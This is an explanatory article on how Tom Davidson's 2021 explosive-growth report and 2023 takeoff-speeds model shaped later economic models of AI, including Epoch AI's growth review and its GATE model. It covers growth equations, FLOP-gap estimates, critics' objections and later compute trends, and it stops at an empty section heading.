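# How Tom Davidson's explosive growth report shaped later models of AI takeoff and industrial explosion

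## How Davidson's 2021 report says AI could accelerate economic growth

In writing about artificial intelligence (AI), explosive growth means that gross world product, the value of everything the world produces in a year, grows by more than 30% a year. In recent decades it has grown by about 3% a year. In *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, Tom Davidson (2021) argued that AI able to replace human workers could plausibly cause explosive growth. Davidson was then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker since renamed Coefficient Giving, and followed the report in 2023 with a model of how quickly AI might move from partial to full automation. Epoch AI, a research group, reviewed the growth argument and built an economic model called GATE. The research organisation Forethought has since written about accelerating progress in AI software and in physical industry. Much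 of this work depends on a question from growth economics about what happens to output once an economy can produce its own workers.

The 2021 report began as a check on a colleague's forecast. Ajeya Cotra had given about an 80% chance to the arrival by 2100 of AI that would push world growth to 20–30% a year. Standard economic projections put growth at around 3% or less until then, and if they were reliable, Cotra's forecast had to be wrong. At 3% growth the world economy doubles every 20 to 30 years, and at 30% it doubles every two or three. Davidson illustrates faster change with mobile phones in a plain-language companion, *Report on Whether AI Could Drive Explosive Economic Growth* (2021). The first commercial model went on sale in 1983, and by 2021 about 3.5 billion people used smartphones. At ten times the pace, that change would have taken four years.

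### Two records of growth

In the richest and most technologically advanced countries, income per person has grown by about 2% a year for 150 years, with no sign of speeding up. Over the past 10,000 years, however, growth in world output has accelerated. It first passed 0.03% a year around 5000 BCE, 0.3% around 1400 and 3% shortly after 1900, so the first tenfold increase took more than six thousand years and the second about five hundred. Extrapolating from this longer record gives 30% growth within decades, whereas extrapolating from the 150-year record gives 2% growth in 2100.

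David Roodman, also at Open Philanthropy, had already made the second kind of extrapolation formally in *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020). He treated world output as a single quantity whose growth rate depends on its size, added random shocks, and fitted the model to estimates from 10,000 BCE to 2019. Actual output mostly falls between the 40th and 60th percentiles of the simulated paths. Extended into the future, the model predicts that output becomes infinite, with a median date of 2047. Infinite output is impossible, and the model also underestimates growth in the nineteenth century and overestimates it since 1990. Its median growth rate for 2020 was 7%, compared with a recent trend of about 3%. When Davidson rebuilt the extrapolation to start from recent growth rates, the median date for reaching 30% growth moved from 2043 to around 2090. In *On the probability distribution of long-term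 changes in the growth rate* (2026), Roodman still estimates 2047 for the explosion and adds that theory explains accelerating growth more easily than constant growth.

Nobody can tell from a fitted curve whether whatever drove the past acceleration still operates. Most of Davidson's argument therefore concerns the mechanism.

### Why growth sped up, and why it stopped speeding up

Economists call an input to production accumulable when more output leads to more of it. Machines are accumulable because a society can use part of its output to build more. For most of history, people were accumulable too, because better harvests fed more children and more of them survived to work. The larger population also had more ideas, which improved technology.

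Economists call ideas non-rivalrous because many factories can use the same design for a lathe at once, though only one can use a particular lathe at a time. Doubling the number of factories and workers would therefore double output without any new ideas, and improving the designs as well would more than double it. A society that can accumulate people, machines and ideas together then has proportionally more output to invest in the next round. Davidson offers a stylised case in which every hundred new ideas let the population double. A small early population might need 3,000 years to think of a hundred ideas, a larger one 1,000 years, and a still larger one only 300.

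Around 1880, people in richer countries began to have fewer children as their incomes rose, a shift known as the demographic transition. More output then made people richer instead of increasing the population, which broke the feedback loop in which ideas raised output, output raised population, and a larger population produced more ideas. Frontier growth has been roughly steady since about 1900, as one would expect from this account.

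Some evidence supports this account. The economist Michael Kremer compared five regions that had been out of contact since about 10,000 BCE and found that their ranking by technology in 1500 exactly matched their ranking by initial population. But five cases are a small sample, and a better supply of domesticable plants and animals could explain part of the ranking. Most economists who write about very long-run growth think instead that a structural change around the industrial revolution raised growth once. The estimates of early output are too poor to settle the question, and Davidson allows that growth may have been roughly flat from 5000 BCE to 1600. Anyone who thinks growth rose only once has less reason to expect AI to restart an old pattern of accelerating growth, and must rely instead on what modern growth models imply when machines can do people's work.

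### What changes when an economy can build workers

Davidson asks the reader to imagine that Google announces robots able to do any job more cheaply than a person. Total labour is then human labour plus robot labour, and firms can invest in more robots, so labour can again grow as output grows. New ideas raise output, firms can invest the extra output in more AI workers, and those workers produce more ideas.

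The arithmetic needs only two equations. In today's economy, machines account for about 40% of the return to production, so doubling the machines while the workforce stays fixed raises output by only about a third. Investment in machines alone soon runs into diminishing returns. Now suppose that output can pay for both machines and AI workers, and let X stand for the combined stock. Doubling X doubles output, which gives

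Y = A × X,

where Y is yearly output and A is the output that each unit of X yields in a year. A rises as technology improves. If society invests a fixed share s of its output in more X, then

dX/dt = s × Y = s × A × X,

and X grows at the rate s × A. While A is constant, output grows at that rate too. Take s = 0.2. With A = 0.25, a stock worth $100 yields $25 a year, of which $5 goes into new stock, and the economy grows by 5%. With A = 1.5, the same stock yields $150, investment is $30, and growth is 30%. Wear and tear lowers both figures, and Davidson's version of the formula subtracts the rate of depreciation.

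Replacing workers is therefore not enough to produce 30% growth. If A stayed at 0.25, the economy would grow by 5% a year, or by 25% if it invested all its output. Growth accelerates as A rises. If technology improved by 2% a year regardless of AI, A would take about ninety years to rise sixfold, from 0.25 to 1.5. For A to rise quickly, AI has to speed up research as well as production, or become much cheaper to build. In the models Davidson studied, growth could take a few decades to reach 30% after the robots became available, though he expected the real transition to take years.

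### Harder research

One worry is that ideas are getting harder to find. In semi-endogenous growth models, research improves technology, but each further percentage gain takes more research than the last. These models explain why an exponentially growing number of researchers has produced only steady growth in income, and they imply that growth will slow as population growth does. Davidson gives about 75% weight to this explanation of modern growth, which is also why the report treats stagnation as a serious possibility for a century without advanced AI.

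The returns to research have fallen steeply on some measures. Nicholas Bloom and colleagues' estimate from twentieth-century US data implies that each time technology doubles, sustaining the same percentage rate of progress takes eight to nine times as much research effort. The number of human researchers cannot grow that fast for long, but the number of AI researchers might, because it would grow with output.

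Davidson tests this with a model in which machines contribute to both goods production and research. With a rounded version of the Bloom estimate, growth accelerates if β/(1 − α) exceeds 3, where α is the share of machines in producing goods and β their share in research. At today's shares of 0.4 each, the ratio is about 0.67 and growth does not accelerate. The ratio reaches 3 when both shares are 0.75, and 9 with full automation if a tenth of production still depends on a fixed resource such as land. If AI did all the research but making goods still required people, the same pessimistic estimate would give no lasting acceleration. Davidson's main answer is that automated researchers would probably find ways to automate production too, which is plausible but is not a result of the model.

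### Tasks that stay manual

*Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (Aghion, Jones and Jones, 2018) supplies the other framework that later work has had to address, a task-based model. Output combines many tasks, and doing one very well cannot make up for doing another badly. Davidson uses the example of a cheese sandwich. If machines make bread and cheese very quickly but a person still has to put them together, sandwiches appear no faster than that person can work. Across an economy, spending shifts towards the tasks that remain slow, so a single essential task that nobody can automate eventually limits how fast total output can grow.

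Benjamin Jones, who co-wrote the chapter, reviewed Davidson's report and judged 30% growth very unlikely, largely on these grounds. He pointed to an Illinois farmer who harvested 3.5 million pounds of corn in twelve hours with one combine in 2018. Such productivity barely raises national output, because farming has shrunk from about half of the economy to a couple of percent.

Davidson replied that a great deal of growth could happen before the remaining tasks began to limit it. Jones calculated that if AI performed half of all tasks with unlimited productivity, income per person would rise by only 50%. Davidson got a fourfold rise, using an elasticity of substitution of two thirds. This elasticity measures how easily more of one task can make up for less of another. When it is below 1, the tasks with limited output cap the total. An economy growing by 30% a year would quadruple in little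 more than five years, but the definition of explosive growth that Davidson uses for assigning probabilities requires more than ten years of such growth, or roughly a fourteenfold rise. On the same formula, with output of the human tasks held fixed, AI would have to take over nearly three quarters of tasks to produce that rise, though not all of them.

The disagreement over whether AI could accelerate growth has narrowed but not ended. Charles Jones (2026), in *AI and Our Economic Future*, accepts that automating intelligence could raise growth above its long-run rate of 2%, but expects "weak links", the tasks that hold back overall output, to slow the rise. Epoch AI's *AI and explosive growth redux* calls the drag from these tasks overrated, but still advises only moderate confidence that growth will accelerate.

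### Bottlenecks and missing signs

Automating a task does not guarantee that adding more machines will improve the result. Benjamin Jones observed that more self-driving cars will not get anyone across town sooner, and may add to the traffic. If AI scientists need a larger particle collider to choose between theories, they will have to wait for someone to build it. He also expected displaced workers and the owners of outdated equipment to block change, as they already do at ordinary rates of growth. He did not accept past increases in growth as a precedent for a rise of around thirty percentage points, because growth has risen by only about three.

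Davidson answered the last point by imagining two economists in 1600, one of whom reasoned as Jones did and would have dismissed 3% growth as absurd. On regulation, he replied that a single region willing to automate could grow explosively, and that others would then copy it or see it dominate the world economy. That reply has some force against political obstacles but much less against slow experiments and long construction times, which delay every country. On those, Davidson offered only loose comparisons. China averaged 9.5% growth for four decades, though by catching up, and some biological populations grow far faster than 30% a year. By the end of the exchange, Jones found a decade of 30% growth more plausible than a sustained run of it.

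The economist William Nordhaus devised seven tests to check economic data for signs of an approaching acceleration in growth driven by information technology. On US data, five tests gave evidence against an approaching acceleration, and the other two suggested it would come around 2100. Davidson accepted this as evidence against explosive growth within about twenty years, but not later in the century. Newer figures are ambiguous. CSIS's *America's Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data* puts US labour productivity growth at 2.4% a year since 2022, up from 1.3% between 2013 and 2019, but finds that the pattern across sectors looks more like firms shedding surplus staff than a return on new technology. Forecasters also disagree about how much AI will add to annual growth over a decade, with estimates ranging from 0.1% to 30%, according to AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar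 Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (2026).

### The odds, and what they leave out

Davidson puts the probability of explosive growth this century at more than 10%. This combines a probability of more than 30% that sufficiently advanced AI arrives in time with a probability of more than one third that explosive growth follows if it does. In an appendix, Davidson gives central estimates of about 45% for AI arriving in time, 60% for explosive growth following and 30% for explosive growth overall, but warns that the last figure could have been anywhere from 15% to 60% on a different day. Economists who work on growth were far more sceptical, though long-run forecasting was not their speciality. In the survey Davidson consulted, every expert was 90% confident that average growth in income per person would stay below 5% until 2100. The organisers had shown them only twentieth-century data and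 had not raised the possibility of advanced AI, so the survey is weak evidence about growth if such AI existed.

Davidson took the dates in this estimate mainly from Cotra's forecast of when developers could afford enough computation, and did not model AI development himself. The probability calculation also skips the years of partial automation and goes straight to a "virtual worker", AI that can do anything a top professional could do remotely. Davidson's 2023 takeoff report examined how quickly automation would spread from the first tasks to the last. The 2021 report's appendix gives about a 25% chance that an unanticipated bottleneck would prevent explosive growth, a figure Davidson based on very little research and did not break down by cause. Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu examined possible bottlenecks in a 2023 review.

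## The 2023 takeoff report and its playground model

Two years after the growth report, Davidson's *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (2023) split the arrival of AI that can replace workers into stages and simulated how long they would take. Its main result is a takeoff speed, the number of years from when AI could readily take over 20% of cognitive tasks to when it could take over all of them. The median was about three years.

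Davidson says the framework "augments growth models to make predictions about takeoff speed". The growth models behind the 2021 report do not specify how quickly automation spreads from a few tasks to all of them, or how long it then takes to build enough computers for AI to far outproduce the people it replaced. Davidson estimated both using forecasts of computing power, which build on Ajeya Cotra's 2020 "biological anchors" report, usually called Bio Anchors.

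### From Bio Anchors to a feedback loop

Cotra measured AI development in FLOP (floating-point operations), the individual arithmetic steps a computer performs. Bio Anchors uses reference points such as the computing capacity of the human brain to estimate how many FLOP it would take to train transformative AI, meaning AI with effects on the scale of the industrial revolution. Davidson's companion post, *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, divides this forecast into three parts: the FLOP needed with 2020 algorithms, a steady fall in that requirement as algorithms improve, and steady growth in the largest training runs. The forecast date is the year in which the largest run reaches the required FLOP.

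Davidson kept Cotra's estimates of the training requirement but rebuilt the rest of the model. In the Full Takeoff Model (FTM), the simulation behind the 2023 report, research spending improves algorithms and chips with diminishing returns, as in a semi-endogenous growth model. AI also starts doing some of that research before it can do all of it.

The model tracks effective compute, which is physical computation multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms that use it. For the largest training run at any time,

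effective compute = software × FLOP per dollar × dollars spent.

Software here means only algorithmic efficiency. If better algorithms get the same result with half the computation, software has doubled, which has the same effect in the model as doubling the number of chips.

At each time step, the simulation multiplies the three quantities and calculates which tasks AI trained with that much effective compute could perform. It also checks that there are enough chips to run AI in place of everyone who does those tasks. Automation then raises output in software research, chip research and the rest of the economy. The *Description of the Full Takeoff Model* gives each of these its own production function. Better algorithms and chips directly raise the effective compute available at the next time step, and a larger economy raises it through spending. If economic growth goes from 3% to 7% a year,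 spending on the largest training run grows four percentage points faster.

In these milestones, AI can "readily" automate a task if doing so would be profitable and organisations could make the necessary changes within a year if they treated them as a priority. Davidson weights tasks by what people earned from doing them in 2020. About half of the world's $100 trillion output goes to labour, so AI able to automate 20% of tasks could add around $10 trillion a year.

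### How much harder the last tasks are

Davidson's best guess was that full automation would take 10^36 FLOP with 2020 algorithms, and 20% automation would take 10^32. This difference, the FLOP gap, is four orders of magnitude (OOMs), or a factor of 10,000. He thought anything from one to eight OOMs was plausible because the evidence is weak and conflicting.

After comparing OpenAI's GPT-2 with GPT-3, which used about 300 times as much training computation, Davidson guessed that going from 20% to full automation might take two improvements of that size, or about five orders of magnitude (OOMs). A comparison with human brains suggests a smaller gap. A brain 10% larger goes with about five extra IQ points, so by extrapolation a brain ten times larger would have about 120 extra points, which would seem to be enough. An AI model ten times larger might need a hundred times as much training computation,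 or two OOMs. But this comparison ignores the possibility that AI will be much better at some tasks than at others, and so could automate a fifth of all work long before it could do the rest. The gap would be narrower if AI had to be nearly able to do whole jobs before firms could use it for parts of them, since it is awkward to automate a fifth of a job when its parts depend on one another.

A wider gap makes takeoff slower. In the model, if the requirement for full automation stays the same, a wider gap also makes full automation arrive earlier, because useful AI appears sooner and has longer to help with research. Davidson presents this as a general lesson, but it depends on changing one number while holding the others fixed. Whatever makes the last tasks unusually hard might also make AI a poor substitute for people in research, in which case a slower takeoff could come with later full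 automation.

### Crossing the gap without AI's help

Davidson first estimated how long the crossing would take if AI did none of the work. He assumed that investment would continue roughly on trend until AI could readily automate 6% of tasks. Companies and governments would then "wake up" to its value, and spending would accelerate. After that, the share of the world's AI chips used in the largest training run would triple each year until it reached a cap, and worldwide spending on AI chips would double about every three years.

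The remaining growth comes from research. Davidson's fit to past data gives about five doublings of FLOP per dollar for each doubling of cumulative spending on chip research. For software the figure is 1.25 doublings, based on what he calls a shaky estimate of past spending. If cumulative software research grows by 25% a year, software grows by 25 × 1.25, or about 31%, and doubles every 2.2 years. Forethought later called this software ratio r and made it central to its work on a software intelligence explosion.

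Under these assumptions, effective compute grows by about 0.7 OOMs a year at first and by 0.4 once the share of chips reaches its cap. At an average of 0.5 OOMs a year, a gap of four OOMs takes eight years to cross. The FTM includes delays and bottlenecks that this toy calculation leaves out, and without automation it gives about twelve years.

### What partial automation adds

Suppose AI takes over a share x of tasks and people move to the others. If AI only matches what people used to produce, total output rises to 1/(1 − x) times its old level, because the same workforce is spread over fewer tasks. If AI automates half of all tasks, each remaining task gets twice as many people and output doubles.

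AI would soon produce far more than people did in the tasks it took over. How much this helps depends on the elasticity of substitution between tasks, which economists set through a parameter ρ. In a simple task-based model,

Y = [average of (output of each task)^ρ]^(1/ρ),

where a negative ρ means that tasks substitute poorly for each other. Set the output of every task before automation to 1. If output in the automated tasks then becomes unlimited, their terms shrink to zero, because ρ is negative. Only the human tasks remain in the sum. They make up a share 1 − x of the total and each produces 1/(1 − x), so

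Y = [(1 − x) × (1/(1 − x))^ρ]^(1/ρ) = 1/(1 − x)^(1 − 1/ρ).

Davidson's best guess for ρ is −0.5, which makes the exponent 3. Automating a fraction x of tasks therefore multiplies output by between 1/(1 − x) and 1/(1 − x)^3. Automating 20% of tasks multiplies output by 1.25 to 1.95, automating 50% by 2 to 8, and automating 75% by 4 to 64.

A ρ of −0.5 corresponds to the elasticity of two thirds in Davidson's 2021 reply to Benjamin Jones. The fourfold rise Davidson calculated in that reply becomes eightfold here because workers also move to the remaining tasks.

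The full model limits output more tightly. It reserves a fixed share of tasks for physical capital, such as machinery, and neither people nor AI can do them. Even with unlimited cognitive labour from AI, output would rise only about sixfold until the economy built more capital. The full *Takeoff speeds report* gives a figure of about fourfold. Chip research could speed up about a hundredfold under the same conditions, though Davidson calls his settings for these bottlenecks a wild guess. In software research, the computers that run experiments are the limit instead of machinery.

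### Why the answers differ

With automation included and every parameter at its best-guess value, takeoff lasts about five years. Epoch AI also ran the model 10,000 times, drawing each parameter at random from a range between a conservative and an aggressive value. Among the runs that reached full automation by 2100, the median takeoff was 2.9 years. A tenth of these runs took less than 0.8 years, and another tenth took more than 12.5 years.

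The median is shorter than the best guess partly because Davidson replaced random draws that combined low training requirements with a wide FLOP gap. Those draws implied that the AI of the time could already automate a noticeable share of work. Replacing them lowered the median gap from 4 OOMs to 3.3. Some draws also make AI research much easier to automate than the rest of the economy. In those runs, AI is already speeding up its own development by the time it can automate 20% of all tasks.

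Davidson's model gave a median date of 2043 for full automation of cognitive tasks. Bio Anchors had given 2053, and Davidson used its distribution of training requirements, so the difference comes from faster spending and from AI's contribution to research and growth. The forecast was very uncertain, with a tenth of the runs reaching full automation before 2030 and at least a tenth not reaching it before 2100. When Davidson lowered the median training requirement from about 10^36 to 10^31 FLOP, the median date moved to 2033 and the median takeoff shortened to 1.7 years.

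In the model, explosive growth begins before full automation. Two years before full automation, gross world product has a median doubling time of 2.4 years, or growth of about 33% a year. One year before, the doubling time is 0.7 years. Davidson warns that these rates are very probably too high, because AI in the model is deployed throughout the economy as soon as it is capable enough.

The growth also comes from a different source than in 2021. In the earlier argument, output grew at a rate s × A, and AI researchers raised A by improving technology of every kind. In the FTM, AI automates research only on AI software and computer hardware. Total factor productivity (TFP), the general level of technology, rises at a fixed rate that AI does not affect. Output accelerates because AI workers become more numerous and more efficient, while physical capital accumulates more slowly. Growth in the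 model should be too slow because it omits AI's effect on the rest of science, though omitting deployment delays pushes growth too high.

### The playground

Epoch AI programmed the FTM and built a website where anyone can run it. As Epoch AI's *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds* explains, users enter their own parameter values and get graphs and summary tables. They can change the training requirement, the FLOP gap, the returns to research, the growth of investment before and after wake-up, and the strength of the bottlenecks. The site also compares scenarios and shows how much each parameter matters. The training requirement affects takeoff speed most, followed by the FLOP gap, and then by the penalty for having many researchers work in parallel and the returns to software research.

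Some assumptions are less visible, such as how the code derives the requirements for low levels of automation from two numbers the user enters, the requirement for full automation and the FLOP gap. Suppose a user decides the hardest tasks are harder than Davidson thought, and raises the full-automation requirement to 10^39 FLOP and the gap to seven OOMs. The requirement for 20% automation stays at 10^32, as intended, but the requirement for 5% automation falls about twelvefold. Wake-up then comes roughly two and a half years sooner, though the user has learned nothing new about easy tasks.

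### Limitations and critics

Davidson acknowledges that the FTM has no lag between developing AI and deploying it, and no lag while displaced workers find other tasks. The model treats computation and algorithms as the only inputs to AI, although developers also need data and training environments. It also assumes that capabilities improve smoothly. Investment grows at rates Davidson set by hand, regardless of the returns investors might expect.

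Davidson adjusted the results by eye for these omissions. He added about ten percentage points to the probability of a takeoff lasting less than a year, mostly to allow for a sudden jump in capability, and otherwise lengthened takeoff by about 30%. His median stayed at three years, with a 10% chance of less than 0.3 years and a 10% chance of more than 20. In the companion post, he expected deployment to take longer, with about ten years between AI being deployed in 20% of economic tasks and in more than 95%, assuming that AI remains aligned with human intentions. That delay matters more for economic growth than the three-year figure.

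Other critics attacked the foundations that the FTM shares with Bio Anchors. Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) expected some new approach to AI to make calculations based on existing methods irrelevant. The blogger nostalgebraist argued that an elaborate model could depend almost entirely on one or two guessed numbers. In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), Scott Alexander finds no shift of the kind Yudkowsky predicted, but concludes that a single badly estimated number, the rate of algorithmic progress, caused most of the error in the Bio Anchors forecast.

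### The forecasts against the record

Cotra had relied mainly on a study of image classifiers, in which the computation needed to match a 2012 system halved about every 16 months, and had assumed slower progress for transformative AI. Davidson kept Cotra's cautious doubling time of 2.5 years for algorithmic efficiency, although he knew that most measurements were between one and two years. He noted that a faster rate could bring full automation forward by two to five years.

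Progress in language models has been much faster. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a 2026 review, cites three estimates that efficiency improves roughly three- to fourfold a year. One of them, from Epoch AI, is that the computation needed to reach a given level of performance halves about every eight months. At that rate, efficiency rises about thirteenfold in 2.5 years, compared with the doubling in Davidson's model. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* estimates a 16- to 60-fold gain per year for models from 2023 to 2025. Its figures are not directly comparable with the others because they measure how quickly the computation needed to match an existing capability falls, and include improvements made after the main training run.

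Physical computation has also grown quickly. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, estimates that the training compute of frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, or 0.7 OOMs a year. Davidson had expected about that much growth from computation *and* algorithms combined, and only after wake-up. Chip performance per dollar has doubled every 1.7 years since 2023, whereas he had forecast a doubling roughly every three years just after wake-up. Epoch AI also estimates that the duration of frontier training runs has grown by about 1.4 times a year, a trend that neither Cotra nor Davidson included. Longer runs may stop adding to compute growth around 2027, since runs of more than about nine months make little economic sense.

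Alexander still considers the two forecasts close on spending and on the price of computation. Using Epoch AI's data and projections, he estimates that effective compute grows 10.7-fold a year, combining 3.6-fold growth in physical compute with threefold growth from algorithms. At that rate, effective compute would grow by four orders of magnitude in just under four years without help from AI, half as long as in Davidson's toy calculation.

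In 2025 John Crox updated the FTM with newer figures and, as Alexander reports, got full automation around 2030. Faster growth alone gives a date of about 2034, but Crox also cut the training requirement from 10^36 to about 2 × 10^32 FLOP, arguing that AI could already do a few percent of the work of AI research.

There is a good case for some cut. The largest training run known to Epoch AI by mid-2026, for xAI's Grok 4, used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. If algorithms became three times as efficient each year for five years, that run would be equivalent to roughly 10^29 FLOP with 2020 algorithms. On Davidson's best-guess settings, automation of the general economy begins only at about 10^30 FLOP, but AI trained with this much compute already does paid work.

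The 1.25 estimate for software is less clearly wrong. Efficiency would have tripled each year even at Davidson's ratio if research inputs had grown 2.4-fold a year, so the faster progress could reflect either more research or better returns to it.

The 6% trigger for wake-up is even harder to check, because there is no straightforward way to measure what share of tasks AI could automate. Investment has surged regardless. Capital spending on AI is approaching $1 trillion a year, according to Epoch AI, and much of the world's AI computing power is still outside the leading laboratories, so they can expand faster than total chip production for a few more years. After that, their growth will depend on how many chips the world makes, much as in the FTM once the largest training run reaches its maximum share. Davidson had to assume how much the world would then be willing to spend, whereas in Epoch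 AI's GATE an optimising planner chooses the level of investment. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) traces both the FTM and GATE to the method of Bio Anchors.

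## Epoch's growth review and its GATE model

Davidson's reports left open how seriously to take the many objections to explosive growth and how much a society would choose to invest as AI improved. Epoch AI worked on both questions. Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu reviewed the arguments in 2023, and in March 2025 Epoch released GATE, a model that Erdil had started and Besiroglu coordinated.

Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive growth from AI automation*, set out to "build on Davidson's analysis". Davidson gave them feedback, and Open Philanthropy supported the project. Erdil and Besiroglu kept the 30% threshold but made it easier to meet. They require only one year in which world output is more than 30% above its previous peak, whereas Davidson's probabilities require more than ten.

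### Three routes to explosive growth

Erdil and Besiroglu's main argument generalizes Davidson's feedback loop between output and ideas. If the economy can accumulate AI workers as well as machines, whether growth accelerates depends on how much output rises when both double and technology stays the same. Using Bloom's estimate of how quickly ideas get harder to find, they calculate that growth accelerates if output rises by at least about 60%. In standard theory output doubles, so growth could still accelerate even if scarce land or other bottlenecks made the increase much smaller.

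Growth could also become explosive without any improvement in technology, if AI workers were cheap enough. In their simplest model, this happens when

cost of one AI worker ≤ $150,000 × s^(10/7),

where s is the share of output that society invests. This in effect puts a price on A in Davidson's growth rate of s × A. At 2023 prices, they estimated that enough computing hardware to match one human brain would cost about $15,000, so investing 20% of output would be sufficient. Many countries already invest that much. But estimates of the brain's computation are very uncertain. If it were ten times higher, an AI worker would cost $150,000 and society would have to invest everything it produced. Cheaper chips would help, while the cost of robots, which the calculation omits, would make the condition harder to meet.

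Even a one-off rise in output could be explosive if it happened quickly. Erdil and Besiroglu use the same task-based formula as Davidson's takeoff report. If a tenth of tasks stay manual and ρ is −1, automating the rest raises output a hundredfold, and growth averages more than 30% a year if the change takes less than about eighteen years. They trust this argument least because it assumes almost unlimited AI labour for every automated task. By their estimate, all the world's computing hardware at the time they wrote could run at most 100 million human-equivalent workers.

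### Why growth might stay below 30%

Erdil and Besiroglu consider nine objections and rate each "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to block explosive growth. *Explosive Growth from AI*, Epoch AI's summary of the review, lists regulation, slow automation and the difficulty of getting AI systems to do what their users want as the strongest objections.

Regulators could restrict large training runs or require people to supervise AI in courts and hospitals, but these rules would have to last for decades across much of the world to prevent explosive growth. Erdil and Besiroglu compare them with England's attempt to keep its industrial technology from spreading by banning skilled workers from emigrating and firms from exporting machinery. Smugglers got workers, machines and blueprints out anyway, and England had repealed the bans by the 1840s. The comparison is weaker for AI because the largest training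 runs need computing facilities that are hard to hide. Erdil and Besiroglu accept that this makes enforcement easier until better algorithms and chips make training cheap.

Slow automation could spread the gains over too many years for growth to be explosive. If output rose 10,000-fold over 80 years, growth would average only 12% a year. Drawing on Davidson's 2023 report and other sources, Erdil and Besiroglu estimate that the largest plausible gap between AI's first noticeable economic effects and full automation is about ten orders of magnitude of training compute. They think crossing it would take no more than 30 to 40 years. They add that growth would be fastest near the end, because automating the last tasks removes the last bottlenecks. That reply works only if those tasks can be automated.

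If AI proves unreliable, people may have to keep making important decisions. Suppose people keep a quarter of tasks for this reason, and tasks are very poor substitutes for one another (ρ = −2). Output then rises only eightfold, and growth averages 30% a year only if that rise happens within about eight years. Erdil and Besiroglu consider both assumptions pessimistic.

Limits on land and energy seem more likely to end explosive growth than to prevent it. Built-up land could expand about a hundredfold and energy use about a thousandfold, and an economy growing by 30% a year takes about eighteen years to grow a hundredfold. An unforeseen bottleneck is harder to dismiss. After farming spread, growth sped up by about 1.5 orders of magnitude before slow population growth began to limit it. From that one case, a simple statistical rule gives a 40% chance that some new limit will appear before growth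 speeds up by another factor of ten. Erdil and Besiroglu settle on a much lower figure after looking at specific candidates, but those candidates could not include a bottleneck nobody has thought of.

Epoch's review concludes that explosive growth this century is about as likely as not if AI can do nearly all human work, and that a probability below 20% would be unreasonably low. Davidson's central estimate for the same question is slightly higher, at 60%, even though the review's definition is easier to satisfy.

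### How GATE works

Epoch AI's technical paper *GATE* (2025), short for Growth and AI Transition Endogenous, describes a model with three connected modules. The AI development module converts spending into effective compute, the automation module converts effective compute into tasks that AI can do, and the macroeconomic module combines AI, people and machinery to produce output. Some of that output pays for more chips and research, and the cycle repeats.

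In the AI development module, society can buy more chips, pay for research on better chips, or pay for research on better algorithms. A better algorithm improves every chip already in use, while a better chip design helps only with new purchases. Both kinds of research have diminishing returns, and Epoch took its estimate for hardware from Davidson's 2023 report. Progress also slows as it approaches a ceiling. By default, algorithms can become at most 10,000 times as efficient as they were in 2025. Once they are 100 times as efficient, they are halfway to the ceiling in orders of magnitude, and the same research effort produces half the growth it otherwise would. Epoch also limits total computation because of waste heat, assuming that computers can use no more than 1% of the energy the Earth receives from the Sun.

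Buying chips quickly is also expensive, since chip factories take about two years to build and depend on specialised equipment. If g is the number of new chips bought in a year as a fraction of the existing stock, GATE's default settings multiply their normal price by

[(1 + 2g)^4 − 1] / (8g).

Adding half the existing stock in a year costs 3.75 times the normal price, and doubling the stock costs ten times the normal price.

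The automation module comes most directly from Davidson. Epoch describes its approach as "inspired by Davidson (2023)" and credits the same report with introducing the FLOP gap. The share of tasks that AI can do is

f = f₀ + (1 − f₀) × (log C − log C₀) / G,

where C is the effective compute of the largest training run, C₀ is the level at which automation starts to spread, f₀ is the share already automated, and G is the FLOP gap in OOMs. Suppose full automation takes 10^36 FLOP, the gap is 4, and AI can do 5% of tasks at the start. Automation then begins to spread at 10^32 FLOP. A training run of 10^34 is halfway across the gap in orders of magnitude, so AI can do the original 5% plus half of the remaining 95%, or 52.5%. Each tenfold increase in compute adds about 24 percentage points.

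Davidson measured the FLOP gap from 20% automation to 100%, while GATE's formula measures it from the point where automation first rises above its starting level. In the example, AI reaches 20% automation at about 10^32.6 FLOP, which leaves only 3.4 OOMs to full automation. Someone who copies Davidson's figure of 4 OOMs into GATE therefore gets a narrower gap than he intended. GATE's default is wider, at about six OOMs.

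AI can also handle harder tasks with more inference, the computation it does each time it runs. In GATE's default settings, a hundredfold increase in inference is worth a tenfold larger training run, up to a limit. Training costs money once, however many copies run, while inference costs money every time, so training a larger model can save money when many copies will do the same work.

The number of "digital workers" depends on how much computation each task needs. GATE's default range runs from 10^15 FLOP a year for the easiest tasks to 10^24 for the hardest. In the model, 10^28 FLOP a year was available for running AI at the start of 2025. Even if AI had been capable of the hardest tasks, that would have been enough for only 10,000 digital workers, compared with a human workforce of 3.6 billion.

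The macroeconomic module then calculates output. On the default settings,

Y = A × L^0.65 × K^0.35,

where K is machinery, buildings and other conventional capital, and L combines human and AI labour across all tasks. The parameter ρ is −0.65, so tasks hold one another back slightly more than at Davidson's −0.5. People whose tasks are automated move immediately to the remaining ones. Users can choose the opposite extreme, in which displaced workers never move.

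### Who decides how much to invest

Epoch replaced the FTM's hand-set growth in AI investment with a social planner, an imaginary decision-maker who runs the economy for the benefit of a typical household. Each year the planner divides output between consumption, conventional capital, chips, hardware research and software research. The planner also divides computing power between training AI and running it.

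The aim is to maximize the total value of present and future consumption, with future consumption discounted by 5% a year. A computer starts with a guess at every year's decisions, checks how small changes would affect the total, and keeps adjusting until it finds no further improvement. This method can settle on a plan that isn't the best. Epoch AI advises users who get a strange result to change the settings slightly and check whether it still appears.

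The planner has a reason to invest long before AI earns much, because more chips today bring full automation sooner and the gains after that are enormous. But in the basic model, the planner also knows exactly how much compute full automation will take, which no real investor knows. Epoch therefore offers an option where the planner considers several possible futures. In all but one, automation stops before it is complete, and the planner can rule out those futures only by training larger models and seeing what they can do. Another option makes the planner undervalue research, as a private firm might if competitors could copy its discoveries.

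### What GATE leaves out

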